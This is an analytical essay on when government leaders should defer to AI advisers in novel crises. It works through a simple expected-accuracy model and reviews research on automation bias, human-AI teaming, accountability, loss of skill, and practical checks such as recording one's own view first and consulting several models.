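Lange (2025) reports in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks some AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". On this view, a system qualifies if it is in a better position than its user to provide reliable information, even if it has no beliefs and does not intend to communicate. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise. According to a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. They may be right about expertise, but a user can have reason to trust a system that lacks it, just as a sailor has reason to trust a good barometer.

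Lange thinks replacing one's own reasons with an adviser's judgment is riskier with an AI than with a human expert. A system's success may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. A human expert may also hesitate or give a muddled explanation, which warns the listener, whereas a machine may show no such signs. This objection is weaker now that models write out reasons and express doubts, but they can still give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

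He proposes that users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system probably did not consider

A novel crisis almost always falls under the first exception, so under Lange's rule the minister would not defer to the AI adviser. That may be wise, but the rule doesn't account for the limits of her own experience, which also comes from other kinds of cases. She needs to know whether she or the adviser will do less badly in an unfamiliar situation.

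### A rule with invented numbers

Suppose the adviser and the minister answer yes-or-no questions with the following accuracy.

| | Ordinary cases | Novel cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 80% | 55% |
| Minister | 65% | 60% |

Let *q* be the chance that the case in front of her is novel. Deferring gains her 15 percentage points of accuracy if the case is ordinary and costs her 5 if it is novel. If all errors are equally bad, she should defer when

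0.15(1 − q) > 0.05q

which is true whenever *q* is below 75%. She should therefore defer even if the case is probably novel, because she gains three times as much when it is ordinary as she loses when it is not.

Now suppose that an error in a novel case costs ten times as much as an error in an ordinary one. The right-hand side becomes 0.5*q*, and the limit falls to 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. In general, she should defer when

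q < a / (a + kb)

where *a* is the adviser's advantage in ordinary cases, *b* is the minister's advantage in novel ones, and *k* is how many times worse an error is in a novel case.

High stakes are a reason to distrust the adviser only if the minister does better in novel cases. If she were right in 55% of those cases, like the adviser, she would lose nothing by deferring in them, however serious an error would be. The same adviser can deserve deference from one person and not from another. If a team of forecasters who were right in 75% of ordinary cases and 60% of novel ones replaced the minister, the limit with tenfold stakes would fall from 23% to 9%.

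The minister also has to recognise novel cases. Suppose one case in five is novel, and a warning sign appears in 60% of novel cases and 10% of ordinary ones. The sign raises the chance that a case is novel from 20% to 60%, and its absence lowers the chance to 10%. If all errors are equally bad, she should defer even when the sign appears. If errors in novel cases are ten times as bad, she should rely on her own judgment when it appears.

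Even a perfect warning that a case is novel would help only a little, because the minister is not much better than the adviser at novel cases. If one case in five is novel and an error in a novel case does ten times the harm of an ordinary error, always deferring causes an average harm of 1.06 per case, counting an ordinary error as 1. Never deferring causes 1.08. Deferring only in ordinary cases causes 0.96, about 9% less than always deferring.

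A ministry could measure the first column of the table. It would need about 135 questions answered by each to reliably detect the difference between 80% and 65%. Detecting the difference between 55% and 60% would require about 1,500 novel crises for each, more than any government will ever have. The figures for novel cases will therefore depend on arguments about how skill carries over from other tasks, and people who disagree about those arguments can reasonably set different limits.

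### How people use advice from machines

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine that is more reliable than one's own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries changed their minds. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice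 than none. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9%, are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

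The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when its testing was unfinished (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Testing made little difference to how often the public changed theirs. Military training may explain why the two groups differed, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years later than the public, so the study cannot show the cause.

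Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI advice was much more common than over-reliance on it, because both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who therefore had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that either group distrusted AI.

The two experiments show that people differ in how well they use advice, and that an adviser's effect depends partly on who receives it. But the experiments differ from a cabinet meeting because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail has a right answer, and the participants had a guide showing them what to look for.

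### When people and AI decide together

The largest body of evidence compares people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

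Two tasks from the same set of experiments show how this can happen. The software's accuracy was the same in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were bad at spotting fake reviews improved when they had the AI's answer, but they would have done better by accepting it every time. People who were good at identifying birds did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI. On average across the experiments, people working with an AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

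These early experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents found and analysed 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage. The results were much the same, with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53 but falling 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

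This is a problem for the popular idea that a person with the final say will catch the machine's mistakes. When the machine is better at the task, the person also rejects some of its correct answers, and on average these interventions have done more harm than good. But these are averages over very different tasks, most of which had answers that researchers could score. In a novel crisis, a minister may not know whether she or the machine is the better judge.

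AI advice may also make it harder to admit that nobody knows the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less likely to withhold judgment when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to defer in ordinary cases and think harder in novel ones, because a fluent answer may discourage them from asking whether a case is novel.

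### Reasons to defer more

Crises leave little time, so a commander who insists on checking everything herself may decide too late. AI can speed up some of the work. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the American military, in its war against Iran, used AI software called the Maven Smart System to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

People under stress also reject good information. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A habit of deferring to that system might have saved the passengers. The example doesn't show that deference is generally safer, because a crew that trusts a mistaken system can also shoot down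 an airliner.

Most of the military officers and officials in Friedman's survey would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Such people could improve by deferring even to a mediocre AI adviser, at least on questions with a clear answer. The case for deferring is weaker for a practised team of forecasters, or for an ambassador with information the model lacks.

A minister with an hour to decide doesn't have time to find out whether her AI adviser is reliable. She has to know its record beforehand. If she doesn't, she may want to defer because time is short, but she has no evidence that she should. A government may also have more time than it thinks. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy's advisers used the days they had to find an alternative to bombing.

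### Reasons to defer less

The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), an opinion article, argues that organisations using the same models will develop similar blind spots, so their errors will coincide. Suppose two rival governments each have a 20% chance of misreading the other. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 36%. If they follow the same model and make the same mistakes, both figures become 20%. Sharing a model is therefore five times as dangerous if war requires both governments to be wrong, but safer if one mistake is enough. Shared errors are more clearly harmful within a single government, because five departments that consulted the same model may look like five independent sources.

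The article also warns that a leader can carefully test three options without asking whether they were the right three. A model that gave Kennedy three polished plans for air strikes on the first morning could have led him to do this. A model could equally have suggested a blockade, so the risk depends on whether somebody keeps asking for other ways to see the problem.

A second difficulty is accountability. Parliament can question a minister and voters can remove her, but a model has no office to lose. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that philosophers of science largely agree that trust, as opposed to reliance, is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. In an example from Lackey, a cancer specialist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so. Even if the diagnosis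 is right, she cannot answer his questions, and Lackey thinks an expert should not simply assert it on that basis. A minister who tells parliament that the model recommended war would be in the same position. This is a good argument for requiring her to understand the model's reasons, but a weaker one for rejecting advice she does understand.

Some of the questions, such as how great a loss war would be, are also not the adviser's to settle. If a minister asks a model only whether to send an ultimatum, the answer will include a view on that loss, and she may adopt it without noticing. Chupilkin found that adding one sentence about testing changed how much weight models gave to military success, so the view may also depend on her wording.

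As a safeguard, a leader can ask the model only for the chance of war under each option and weigh the outcomes herself. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this result was exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways. Harford worries about who controls the forecasts, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future and the world's most powerful companies own the systems. A government that defers to one of these systems needs some assurance that its maker has no stake in the answer.

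### Trust at the top and the loss of skill

Senior people may be especially willing to defer to AI. In August 2026 the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI in their jobs. Among executives, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of other managers and 16.3% of workers who managed nobody (Peck 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). The survey measured stated trust, not whether people followed AI's advice on important decisions. It also can't show whether the executives were wrong, since an executive with poor judgment and a good model would be right to trust the model more.

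People who defer to an AI adviser could eventually get worse at judgment for lack of practice, which would give them more reason to defer. Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues set out how this might happen in a 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review*. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes two paths. Managers under time pressure use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to learn from experience. By contrast, managers who must justify their decisions use AI to challenge their own assumptions, and they think harder because they have to fill the gaps in its explanations.

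This is a theory, and the researchers did not measure what happened to any managers, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*. He also describes a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But the workers were describing their own behaviour, and some may have thought less because the task was easy and the AI did it well. The meta-analyses do not settle the question either, since Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates cannot show how working with AI affects learning or retaining skills.

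The theory is plausible for skills that people learn through regular practice with feedback, such as drafting a negotiating position. It is less plausible for judgment about nuclear crises, which nobody gets to practise. Even so, lost skill could harm a country during a crisis, when its officials have to notice that the adviser is wrong. In the worked example, if years of deference lowered the minister's accuracy in novel cases from 60% to 55%, she should always defer under the rule. Deferring would by then be the right choice for her, but her country would be worse off than before.

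### Using advice well

An official can write down her own view before she sees the model's. This preserves information the model may not have and, when the two views differ, lets people check later which was right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites research in which "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, reduced over-reliance. It also cites a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed. Requiring a step such as writing down a view first therefore seems more promising than a general warning.

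Writing down an opinion before seeing the advice has a drawback, because people tend to give their own opinions too much weight once they have formed them. In Raz's argument, a minister who keeps to her own view in a random half of the cases where she disagrees with a better adviser loses much of the benefit of the advice. She should treat her note as a record, and overrule the model only if she can name something specific that it missed. In both aircraft experiments, people answered before seeing the advice, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

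She can also ask what would prove the advice wrong. If the model predicts that a rival will back down within a week, she can ask what she would see by Thursday if the rival were going to fight instead, and have somebody watch for it. The rival might, for example, move blood supplies to the border or call home its diplomats' families. The model can suggest such signs, but an expert on the country should check them, since a model that is wrong about the rival may also suggest the wrong signs. This works best before she acts, because once a government has committed to a course, its officials may have reasons to explain the signs away.

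Consulting several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement will give the minister false confidence. Models from different companies may share much of their training text, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one model must be wrong. It could serve as the kind of warning sign the worked example needs, though its value in real crises is unproven.

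Models often give different advice when asked the same question again, so an official should also ask the same model several times. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which rewording a simulated crisis also changed models' decisions, so she can vary the wording and the order of the options. If the recommendation changes, it depends on details that should not matter, though a recommendation that stays the same may still be wrong.

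Preferring reversible steps makes it safer to defer. In the worked example, suppose the government can largely undo the step the adviser recommends, so that an error in a novel case does twice as much harm as an ordinary one instead of ten times as much. The limit on *q* then rises from 23% to 60%, and the minister can follow the advice in many cases where she would otherwise have to rely on her own judgment.

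A reversible step may also provide information. Suppose a strike gains 10 points if the adviser has read the situation correctly and loses 30 if it has not, and the chance that it is correct is 70%. The expected value of striking now is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. If a naval patrol subtracts 2 points but shows in time whether the adviser is right, the government can strike only when it is, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. Kennedy's blockade worked partly this way, since it gave Khrushchev time to respond and left an air strike available. But some steps only look reversible. In 1914 Germany's mobilisation plan led straight into an attack on Belgium, so a model or minister who treated mobilisation as a mere precaution would have made a grave mistake.

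A ministry can record how well its AI adviser and its officials do on each type of case. It should score both on the same questions and separately record how each did when they disagreed, because deferring changes the decision only in those cases. Somebody has to label each case as ordinary or unusual before the outcome is known. Otherwise, officials who like the adviser will be tempted to call its failures unusual, and those who don't will be tempted to call them typical.

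The records can show how quickly the adviser's accuracy falls as cases become less familiar, and whether the officials' accuracy falls more slowly. That is the nearest measurable substitute for the adviser's accuracy in a truly novel crisis, which the records cannot show. The records also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of each other in 2026, so a year's record may describe a model the ministry no longer uses. The ministry can reduce this problem by saving its old questions, with the evidence available at the time, and putting them to each new model. It would have to exclude any question whose answer the new model could have read in training.
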